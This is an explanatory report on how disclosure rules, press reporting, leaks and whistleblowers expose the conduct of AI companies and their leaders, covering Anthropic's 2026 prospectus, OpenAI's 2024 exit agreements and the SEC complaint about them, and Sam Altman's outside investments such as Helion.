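# Press scrutiny and whistleblower accounts as oversight of AI companies and their leaders

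## What AI companies must disclose and who can act on a disclosure

Press scrutiny and whistleblower accounts are two of the main ways the public learns how AI companies and their leaders behave, including what executives own, whose money they accept, which politicians they support, and what they knew about the dangers of their products. Most of the attention falls on the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, went public long ago and have published quarterly accounts ever since. OpenAI has not gone public, and Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026. So for nearly all the time those two companies were becoming powerful, American law let them keep their finances and most of their leaders' interests private. Much of what outsiders know came from reporters, leaks,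 lawsuits and insiders.

### What a private company can keep to itself

A private company in the United States does not have to publish its accounts, its executives' pay, its shareholders or the contracts it signs with its own directors. Its charter is on public file in the state where it incorporated, usually Delaware. When it raises money from wealthy or institutional investors, it normally files a short public form with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which names the directors and executive officers and gives the amount raised, but little else. Investors see more, but they usually sign non-disclosure agreements.

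A company can lose this privacy by having too many owners. Under Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a company with 2,000 shareholders must start filing public reports even if it never lists its shares. The usual reading of the rule is that each name on the company's register counts as one shareholder, and that investors who hold a stake together through a pooled vehicle are counted individually only if someone set up the vehicle to evade the limit. A commenter at OnlyCFO, a newsletter on company finance, argued that such investors are generally counted individually, so no company can be sure of its own number, but this probably overstates the danger. Either way, a company that wants to stay private has a reason to control who buys its shares.

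A listed company must disclose far more than a private one. It publishes audited annual accounts, quarterly updates and prompt notice of major events. It also reports what its top executives earn, who owns more than 5% of it, and how many shares its directors and officers hold. It makes its first major disclosure before listing, in a registration statement on Form S-1, which contains the prospectus for investors. Securities law makes a company liable for false statements in that document, so a figure there deserves more trust than the same figure in an interview.

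The company can keep even this document confidential for months while SEC staff review drafts. Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had submitted a draft. The notice was two short paragraphs and gave no share count or price. The public version followed on October 26.

### The rule on related-party transactions

Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K is the disclosure rule that bears most directly on executives' private interests. It covers related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and a person or firm with ties to its own directors or executives. The rule's text, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* (eCFR), requires a company to describe any transaction it takes part in if the amount exceeds $120,000 and a "related person" has a direct or indirect material interest.

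Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of the shares, and the immediate family of any of these, including stepchildren, in-laws and anyone sharing the household who is not a tenant or employee. The company must name the person, explain the interest and give its approximate dollar value. For loans, it must also give the largest balance outstanding and the interest rate. An annual report covers the period since the start of the last fiscal year. A prospectus goes back two more fiscal years, and SEC staff have confirmed that the duty applies to a company filing for its first listing.

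The rule disregards an executive's interest in a deal if it comes only from an equity stake below 10% in the other firm, or only from a seat on its board. Suppose an executive and his relatives own 8% of a chip start-up, and the AI company buys $50 million of chips from it. If that stake is the executive's only interest, the company can leave the deal out. If they owned 12%, the company would have to decide whether the interest is material and, if it is, report the purchase.

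If the executive owns 60% of the start-up but the AI company buys nothing from it, there is no transaction to report, even if the start-up's value rises or falls with every product the AI company announces. Item 404 does not require executives to list their outside holdings. This gap is wide in an industry whose leaders invest in one another's suppliers and customers. The outside investments of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, are the best-known example.

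The rule also requires companies to describe how they review such deals and to name any reportable deal that skipped the review. A common safeguard is recusal, in which someone with a personal interest in a decision takes no part in it. The SEC can act against companies that get the disclosure wrong. Securities Law Blog's *Related Party Transactions* (2024) describes several enforcement cases from about a year earlier, including one against the ride-hailing company Lyft, which paid $10 million over a director's undisclosed interest in a private sale of its shares before it went public.

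### What Anthropic's prospectus brought into the open

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows how much a stock market listing can change what a company discloses. The company disclosed that its seven co-founders would hold, through a company of their own, a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board.

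The ownership table in Anthropic's filing let outsiders calculate the founders' wealth, which they previously had to guess. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that each co-founder held roughly 240 million shares. The filing didn't give the total number of shares, so he derived it from another passage, where Anthropic equated 846.8 million shares with 5% of the company. That implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares, of which each founder owns about 1.4%. Together the seven own about a tenth of the company and control just over half of the general vote.

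Smaller entries in the table also show personal interests. The count for Daniela Amodei, the president, includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her spouse. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them. The proxies that give him the votes of two charitable shareholders are irrevocable, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which is based on a review of the 33 exhibits attached to the filing.

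Those exhibits also set out who finances the company and on what terms. Broadcom, a chip maker, will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for equipment, at 9% interest, or 13% during a breach. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Several of these backers also sell to Anthropic. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) adds up what Anthropic has agreed to buy from those three investors. As late as June, Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) could report only that the listing would reveal the size of Amazon's and Google's interests.

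Financial disclosures need careful reading, because a large net loss doesn't always mean that a company is spending more cash than it takes in. Anthropic reported first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.7 billion. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) pointed out that $72.4 billion of the loss consisted of non-cash changes in the value of financial instruments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, reported positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same half-year.

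The rules still allow a company to black out contract terms that it treats as confidential and not material, and Anthropic withheld the prices of its chips and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. Benjamin Mann, who has been at the company since its founding, is also missing from the ownership table, so his stake is unknown.

OpenAI has also sent the SEC a confidential draft filing, and it announced this in June 2026 because it expected a leak, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year. Until OpenAI publishes the filing, outsiders have no equivalent of Anthropic's ownership table.

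### Where the rest of the information comes from

Listed companies' filings sometimes reveal details of their deals with private companies. SpaceX's prospectus records a contract to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter post by Cape Fear Advisors. Filings reveal little about the largest deals. Google includes its sales to Anthropic in a total of hundreds of billions of dollars of cloud orders and doesn't list them separately.

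Interviews put an executive's words on the record, where later events can contradict them, but they establish little beyond what the person was willing to say. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety". Stan (2026) observed in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* that the expected date had been 2027 for months, and that earlier explanations had been the company's valuation and its readiness. The safety explanation may still be true, but an interview can't confirm it.

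A leak is an unauthorised release of internal information, whether or not the information concerns wrongdoing. Leaked documents are useful because their wording is fixed and was not prepared for reporters, but they may be incomplete, out of date or chosen to make a point. Anthropic's prospectus leaked. Reuters saw a copy three weeks before publication and reported that Dario Amodei had earned $18 million in 2025 and that his salary had doubled to $1.4 million in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, relayed the figures and added that the document did not state the founders' percentages, which readers could work out only once the public version appeared.

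Court exhibits can reveal more than press reports or whistleblower accounts, because each side in a lawsuit can force the other to hand over relevant emails and messages, and witnesses testify under oath. But the parties choose which of this material to file, and judges seal some of it. A complaint, the document that opens a case, contains only one side's allegations.

Public registers cover politics and charity:

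- Election-finance reports name people who give more than $200 to a federal candidate or committee, with the date and the donor's employer. The trail often stops at a nonprofit, which can usually spend on politics without naming its own donors.
- Lobbying filings name the client, the lobbyists and the government posts those lobbyists held in the previous twenty years. One registration for Anthropic at the Clerk of the House of Representatives lists a former chief of staff to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers. Later reports add spending and the bills at issue, but nobody has to record what a lobbyist said in the room.
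- Nonprofit tax returns give officers' pay, grants and some dealings with insiders. They matter for OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and still has one above it. They can arrive most of a year late, and public charities may keep donors' names back.

An anonymous source is a person whose identity the reporter knows but withholds from readers. A careful reporter first asks whether the source attended the meeting, read the memo, or heard about it from a colleague. The reporter then looks for a document or a second person with independent knowledge, since two people repeating one colleague's story count as a single source. The reporter also asks what the source stands to gain, checks dates and job titles against public records, and tells an editor who the source is. Before publication, the reporter sends the company the claims and gives it a chance to respond. Anthropic did not comment when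 Reuters asked about the pay figures, and a lack of comment neither confirms nor refutes a story. Readers can check almost none of this, so they have to rely on the outlet's record and on how precisely it describes the source.

### Insiders, critics and litigants

Strictly, a whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, though news coverage tends to use the word for anyone who speaks against an employer. A leaker releases internal information without permission, perhaps out of conscience or perhaps to help a faction or embarrass a rival. Whoever showed Reuters the pay figures was a leaker, and no one alleged that the pay was improper. A public critic argues openly and may reveal nothing confidential. A litigant brings claims to a court, seeking money or an order, and the same person can take all four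 roles within a year.

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on its subject and on who receives it. Public disclosure, which means giving information to the press or the public instead of to the employer or an authority, generally has weaker protection. People who report something risk retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. Contracts can add to this risk. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company even with information that is not confidential, so it can prevent public criticism that a non-disclosure agreement would allow.

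### Who can act

Seven kinds of body can act on a disclosure. Several can issue a subpoena, a binding order to hand over documents or testify.

| Body | What it can do | Where its power ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board of directors | Demand internal documents, hire outside investigators, insist on recusal, dismiss the chief executive | It relies on managers for most of its information, and whoever elects the directors can replace them |
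| Staff | Refuse work, sign open letters, resign together | They have no general right to see documents, and they risk retaliation |
| Investors | Withhold money, vote, inspect some company records, sue on the company's behalf | Many hold few votes or none |
| Legislators | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, change the law | They cannot convict or fine anyone for the conduct they uncover, and the majority party usually controls subpoenas |
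| Regulators | Demand documents and testimony, seek fines and binding settlements | Each has authority only over the subjects that a statute gives it |
| Prosecutors | Use grand juries and search warrants, bring criminal charges | They need evidence of a crime, and many conflicts of interest are legal |
| Courts | Order the release of evidence, award damages, forbid conduct | They wait for someone with the right to sue |

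People with formal power over a company may be unable to enforce their decisions if its employees object. OpenAI's directors were entitled to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. At Anthropic, the trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Unusually, a special class of stock also gives Anthropic's employees a vote on certain limited matters. They lose that vote if they join a competitor.

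The press cannot compel any of these bodies to act or a company to answer. Freedom of information laws let reporters demand records from government agencies, but not from private firms. A newspaper can bring a fact to the attention of a director, senator or attorney general who has the power to demand more, though that person may choose not to use it. Understanding an exposure therefore takes more than reading the published story. It also means finding out what was revealed and how, who acted on it and with which power, and what changed because of it.

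## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI were asked to sign exit agreements that barred them from criticising the company for life. Anyone who declined risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. The agreements also forbade signatories to mention that they existed, which helps explain why outsiders had heard nothing about them.

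Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on governance and forecasting, refused to sign. He announced his resignation in April on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, without mentioning the exit agreement. In a comment on May 11, he confirmed that he had not signed and said the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. He wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future" rather than to reveal anything in particular, and the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied to him.

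His comment spread in a week when people were already asking what was wrong at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike had resigned, and Leike's first public explanation was just "I resigned". The two had led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems. On May 17, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described the exit agreement, which Piper had seen, and gave it as the reason former staff were so quiet.

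OpenAI did not reply before the news site Vox published Piper's story. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company said this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

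### How the equity threat worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in holding-company units that vest over time. Employees generally think of vested units as pay they have already received. On May 22, Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, which showed that OpenAI's paperwork did not treat them that way.

The power to take back vested units came from the holding company's incorporation documents. One clause cancelled a former employee's vested units unless they signed a general release, a promise not to sue, within 60 days. Other clauses let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero and choose who could take part in equity sales. The separation letter included a warning about the 60-day condition, and the papers departing staff then had to sign included the lifelong ban on criticism.

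Departing employees who signed got to keep the units they had already earned. American contract law generally requires each side to give something of value, and letting people keep their own property doesn't normally count. But OpenAI could have argued that the units had always depended on a signature, so that keeping them was a real benefit. AIWI describes the ban as potentially invalid, and OpenAI dropped the threat to take back units before any known court ruling on the question. The threat could work whether or not the ban was valid, because few people would risk most of their wealth to test it in court.

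Departing employees also had little time to get advice. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

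One former employee rejected the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers, threatening instead to bar him from future tender offers if he didn't sign. Tender offers are the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash, and without them he might have had to wait years to sell. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say it had never taken anyone's equity while making that equity very hard to sell. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

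### What Altman said he had known

Altman apologised on X the day after the first report. In his post, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, he acknowledged a provision on "potential equity cancellation" and repeated that the company had never used it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was "on me".

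The leaked documents made both accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that contained the 60-day threat. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on April 10, 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologised for the distress and said the company was fixing the problem, but did not answer the question.

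The signatures show that Altman formally approved the powers to cancel equity, but not that he read the clauses. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have drafted. AIWI overstates the evidence when it summarises Vox as reporting that Altman knew of the provisions. Vox wrote that the documents "complicate" his claim.

In a court declaration described by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov later alleged that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge". Markov filed the declaration alongside a brief from former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, when he was working at Anthropic, a competitor. Neither fact makes the allegation false, but it is one person's account and it contradicts Altman's.

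### Why OpenAI moved within days

In his apology, Altman promised to fix the exit papers but did not release anyone from the agreements they had signed. On May 22, after Vox had published the documents, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a memo to former staff, the company confirmed that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not people had signed. On those terms, Kokotajlo would keep the equity he had given up.

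Written proof probably added to the pressure on OpenAI. After the first report, the company could answer with a general assurance about what it had never done. That was harder once readers could see the clauses and the names of the executives who had signed them. By then, the company had also faced five days of criticism.

The remedy was also cheap, and OpenAI could stop enforcing its own clauses without permission from a regulator, a court or its investors. If, as it said, it had never cancelled any equity, the change cost it no money and removed only the threat of cancellation.

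Anger among current staff may have mattered most. Sources told Vox that the first report caused a "firestorm" inside the company. Even employees with no interest in criticising OpenAI had reason to care, because the same clauses covered their equity and most of them would leave one day. OpenAI's managers also knew what a united staff could do, since hundreds of employees had threatened to quit six months earlier unless Altman returned (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*).

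If the team had noticed the clause a month earlier, as Kwon said, OpenAI may already have been correcting it. But the company was still insisting on seven-day deadlines that spring, and it announced no change until after Vox had published.

### The Right to Warn letter

Releasing people from a ban on criticism did not free them to share confidential information. On June 4, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter about this gap. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four commitments:

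- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

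The fourth demand was the most ambitious, but the signatories limited it by accepting that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, people should use it first and should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had approached Kokotajlo after the Vox report, represented the group without charge.

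The letter revealed no specific incident, so it was public criticism more than whistleblowing in the strict sense. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. DeepMind did not immediately comment. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the letter as part of a familiar pattern at technology companies, in which idealistic employees speak out and the company dissolves their team, then declares the team's work everyone's responsibility.

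### The complaint to the SEC

By July, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a formal complaint with the SEC. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, then wrote to the agency's chair on July 1. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a congressional source and reported on it on July 13, according to *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, KKC. The complaint remained confidential.

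Kohn alleged that OpenAI's agreements had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC and required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities. He also objected to the secrecy around the agreements and to terms that made employees give up whistleblower awards, which the SEC pays to people whose information leads to a successful case. He asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, make OpenAI tell past and current staff about their rights, and fine the company for each improper agreement. OpenAI responded publicly that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

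The complaint was based on SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits anyone from obstructing a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a suspected breach of securities law. The prohibition covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a conversation. Some information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality is exempt.

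OpenAI's private status gave it no protection. The SEC (2023) had already fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 over agreements that made departing staff give up their whistleblower awards. A company can also break the rule without enforcing the clause. The SEC punished the shoe retailer Foot Locker for a similar waiver (*In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc*, 2026), although the agency knew of no attempt to enforce the waiver and of nobody it had deterred from reporting. On that reasoning, OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled any equity would not have been a defence.

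The rule is narrow, however. It protects employees who tell SEC staff that a company has misled its investors, but not those who tell Vox that a model is dangerous, or who tell the SEC about a danger unrelated to securities law. The whistleblowers used an investor-protection rule to attack contracts that worried them mainly because of AI safety.

The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the complaint, though it rarely confirms or denies investigations. Its enforcement of the rule has also weakened. Foot Locker's settlement in May 2026 was the first of its kind since January 2025, according to the law firm Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). Foot Locker paid $148,000 for about 148 agreements, and Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) noted that many earlier penalties had been much larger. J.P. Morgan, for example, paid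 $18 million in January 2024. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreements. At Foot Locker's rate of about $1,000 per agreement, the fine would be about $500,000 for a company then valued at about $80 billion.

### The letters from Congress

Members of Congress acted sooner, though only by asking questions. On July 22, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman asking OpenAI to commit to not enforcing its non-disparagement agreements and to remove any other terms that could penalise staff for raising concerns, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). Kohn called the requests "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect of the old contracts.

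OpenAI answered on July 31, and part of its reply appears in a later letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI told the senators that it had introduced an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March, that its handbook banned retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency, and that it had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. The last statement sounds broader than the May promise, which had excluded mutual agreements.

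In the other letters, members of Congress asked for information to check these assurances. On August 1, Grassley (2024) asked for the revised contracts, the number of times employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. A week later, Warren and Trahan asked how many hotline reports had reached the board, and whether the handbook or an employment agreement would prevail if the two conflicted. They also asked about Altman's outside investments.

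None of these letters was a subpoena, and Grassley, a Republican then in the Senate minority, had limited means to force an answer. OpenAI still answered the first letter in nine days with a written account, which gave later investigators specific claims to check.

### What stayed in place and what Anthropic changed

AIWI counted five former OpenAI employees who had said publicly that the company released them, a small share of the possible signers, though others may have kept quiet. The May promise did not release people with mutual agreements, in which the company also agrees not to criticise the employee, and it did not cover confidentiality duties. The dispute over how safely staff can speak up continued after the new terms. Safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed said their removal would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety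 researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which bans retaliation and recognises the right to report to agencies such as the SEC. AIWI's preliminary review found that the ban might be only a voluntary promise, and that the policy did not clearly separate the people handling complaints from the company's lawyers, personnel department and executives. Even so, as of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

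Anthropic's standard severance agreements had included similar non-disparagement terms. When people began discussing the terms publicly in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had been removing them since June 1, about two weeks after the first Vox report. He said that people who had signed were free to say so and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, later graded companies on whether they explicitly stop such agreements from blocking safety-related whistleblowing. AIWI reported that Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0. These scores measure published commitments, which companies can usually change. Lawmakers have since proposed or passed laws that would bind companies whether or not they agree.

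## Sam Altman's outside investments

Sam Altman made his fortune outside OpenAI. He holds no direct stake in the company and drew a salary of $66,000 in 2024, but he has invested in hundreds of start-ups, and several of them do business with OpenAI. A chief executive with such investments can gain from a deal that is bad for his company. Altman denies using OpenAI to enrich himself, and no court or regulator has ruled on the accusation. OpenAI has published little about how it handles these conflicts, so most of what outsiders know comes from newspaper reports, another company's listing documents and evidence in a rival's lawsuit.

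### What the directors did not know

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It gave no examples. After a staff revolt brought him back, three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

Altman's outside investments were one reason OpenAI's board dismissed him. Directors were uneasy about how little they knew of his holdings, and some felt they could not tell how he might profit from deals he was pursuing for OpenAI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarized Wall Street Journal reporting. Former directors testified in 2026 to a broader reason: a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About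 ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests outside investors' money in young AI companies, and Altman legally owned it for more than two years. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had not told the board. OpenAI had removed him as the fund's owner that spring. Altman later testified that he had only temporarily been general partner, the position that controls a fund. He said he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and that anyone else in the position would have faced "adverse tax consequences". He also said he had never received money from the fund, according to the live trial coverage by Lopatto and Field (2026). His testimony, if true, rules out the suspicion that he profited from the fund, but it does not address Toner's complaint that he kept his ownership from the board.

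After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary does not mention his outside investments or the Startup Fund.

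The board announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy at the same time, but Tong and Tiwary (2024) noted that it gave few details. The board also created an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers. OpenAI never published the details of these safeguards, so outsiders cannot see what would count as a breach of the conflict policy. It did publish its whistleblowing policy, which lists such breaches among the things staff can report (OpenAI, 2024).

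### How the portfolio came to light

The discussion site Reddit revealed one of Altman's largest holdings in its February 2024 prospectus for going public, which showed that he was the third-largest shareholder, with 8.7%. The stake could be worth $435 million, according to *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners* (Robison, 2024). Listing rules required Reddit to disclose the holding, and OpenAI had no part in the disclosure.

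*The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024), published in the Wall Street Journal on June 3, 2024, used company filings and original reporting to value the holdings Altman controlled at $2.8 billion or more. Altman estimated that he and his funds had invested in more than 400 companies. He was borrowing from JPMorgan Chase to buy more stakes, and the Journal later reported that he had pledged start-up shares as collateral. A higher start-up valuation may therefore benefit him before he sells any shares, by letting him borrow more.

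Altman declined to comment on any conflicts. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the 2023 crisis, said Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments". Outsiders could not check this because they had not seen the policies.

In their August 2024 letter, which also questioned OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers, congressional Democrats Warren and Trahan requested the new conflict policy and a list of any audit committee investigations into Altman. They also asked whether anyone had required him to sell a holding or stay out of a decision. They cited the Journal's report throughout this part of the letter and added the case of Rain AI, a chip developer. Altman had invested more than $1 million in the company, and OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips.

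### The Helion proposal

The Journal published the most detailed account of a possible conflict of interest on April 16, 2026. It concerned Helion, a Washington state company trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. Helion has no revenue, and nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce electricity commercially. Altman testified that he first invested in 2015. He chaired its board for about a decade and put in $375 million in 2021.

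By early 2026, Helion was behind on its technical promises and short of cash. According to Business Today, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in a funding round expected to reach $1 billion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation of $5.4 billion. OpenAI declined to invest. Helion then lowered its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, and Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, was expected to lead the round.

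Altman has confirmed that he owns roughly a third of Helion. The table shows what a third is worth at each valuation, ignoring dilution, which shrinks existing owners' percentages when a company issues new shares. It also shows what share of Helion $500 million would buy.

| Valuation of Helion | Worth of a one-third stake | Share that $500 million buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5.4 billion (previous round) | $1.8 billion | 9.3% |
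| $15 billion (reduced round) | $5 billion | 3.3% |
| $35 billion (proposal to OpenAI) | $11.7 billion | 1.4% |

At a $35 billion valuation, Altman's stake in Helion would have gained about $9.9 billion on paper, almost 20 times what OpenAI would have invested. Their interests in the price also conflicted, because each extra $1 billion in valuation would have added about $333 million to Altman's stake and given OpenAI a smaller share of Helion for the same money.

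The gain would have been a little lower. A court exhibit put his stake at about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025, which is about 31% of $5.4 billion rather than a third, and new shares would have diluted it slightly. The gain would also have been hard to cash out. There are few buyers for a stake of that size in a company without revenue, and the cut to $15 billion suggests that the higher price depended on OpenAI.

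Some kind of deal made business sense, because OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity and Microsoft had separately agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant. But the OpenAI staff who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology would work. Some of them avoided the internal Slack channel for discussing it because they feared their messages might end up in court. If that is true, the threat of litigation discouraged employees from writing down the objections that directors most needed to see.

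OpenAI signed a separate agreement that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. OpenAI has never bought or received any Helion power, but Helion has cited the contract in talks with prospective investors, so the contract may have helped raise the value of Altman's Helion shares.

The Journal also reported that Altman asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank had an obvious reason to stay on good terms with Altman, though it may have judged Helion on its merits. OpenAI's conflict procedures might never have applied, because OpenAI was not a party to the deal.

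### Stoke Space and Merge Labs

In summer 2025, Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. Part of the pitch was to build data centres in space. An earlier Journal report, summarised in Goel's *Did Altman eye a SpaceX rival?*, treated the talks mainly as a challenge to Elon Musk's SpaceX. In April 2026, the Journal added that Altman's family office, Hydrazine, had a stake in Stoke, which made the talks look like a possible conflict of interest as well as an ambitious business plan.

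After the Journal enquired, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active. The size of the stake is not public, so outsiders cannot work out what a purchase would have been worth to Altman.

Altman helped set up Merge Labs, a brain-implant company, and sits on its board, but he owns none of it. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing the company. Altman would not profit directly from a deal that favored Merge Labs, but as a director he owes loyalty to it as well as to OpenAI.

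### What his recusal covered

Altman and Helion both answer the criticism by pointing to his recusal. GeekWire reported that when Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, questioned Altman in May 2026, he said the recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their first agreement in 2024, and he did not sign it. He knew of a second agreement in March 2026 but said he was not familiar with its details.

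This leaves out much of what an executive with a financial stake can do. Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). He also made the 2026 investment proposal himself, and the employees who assessed it worked for him and knew what he wanted. He told the court that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and for years he did that work while chairing an energy company.

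He also described a narrower recusal than the Journal did in 2024, when it reported that he had stepped out of the deal talks altogether.

Such an arrangement can still be lawful, because Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, does not forbid a company from dealing with its executives' other businesses. Its law protects a deal if directors without a stake in it approve it in good faith, knowing the important facts. That protection depends on the directors being properly informed, and in 2023 OpenAI's old board complained that it had not been.

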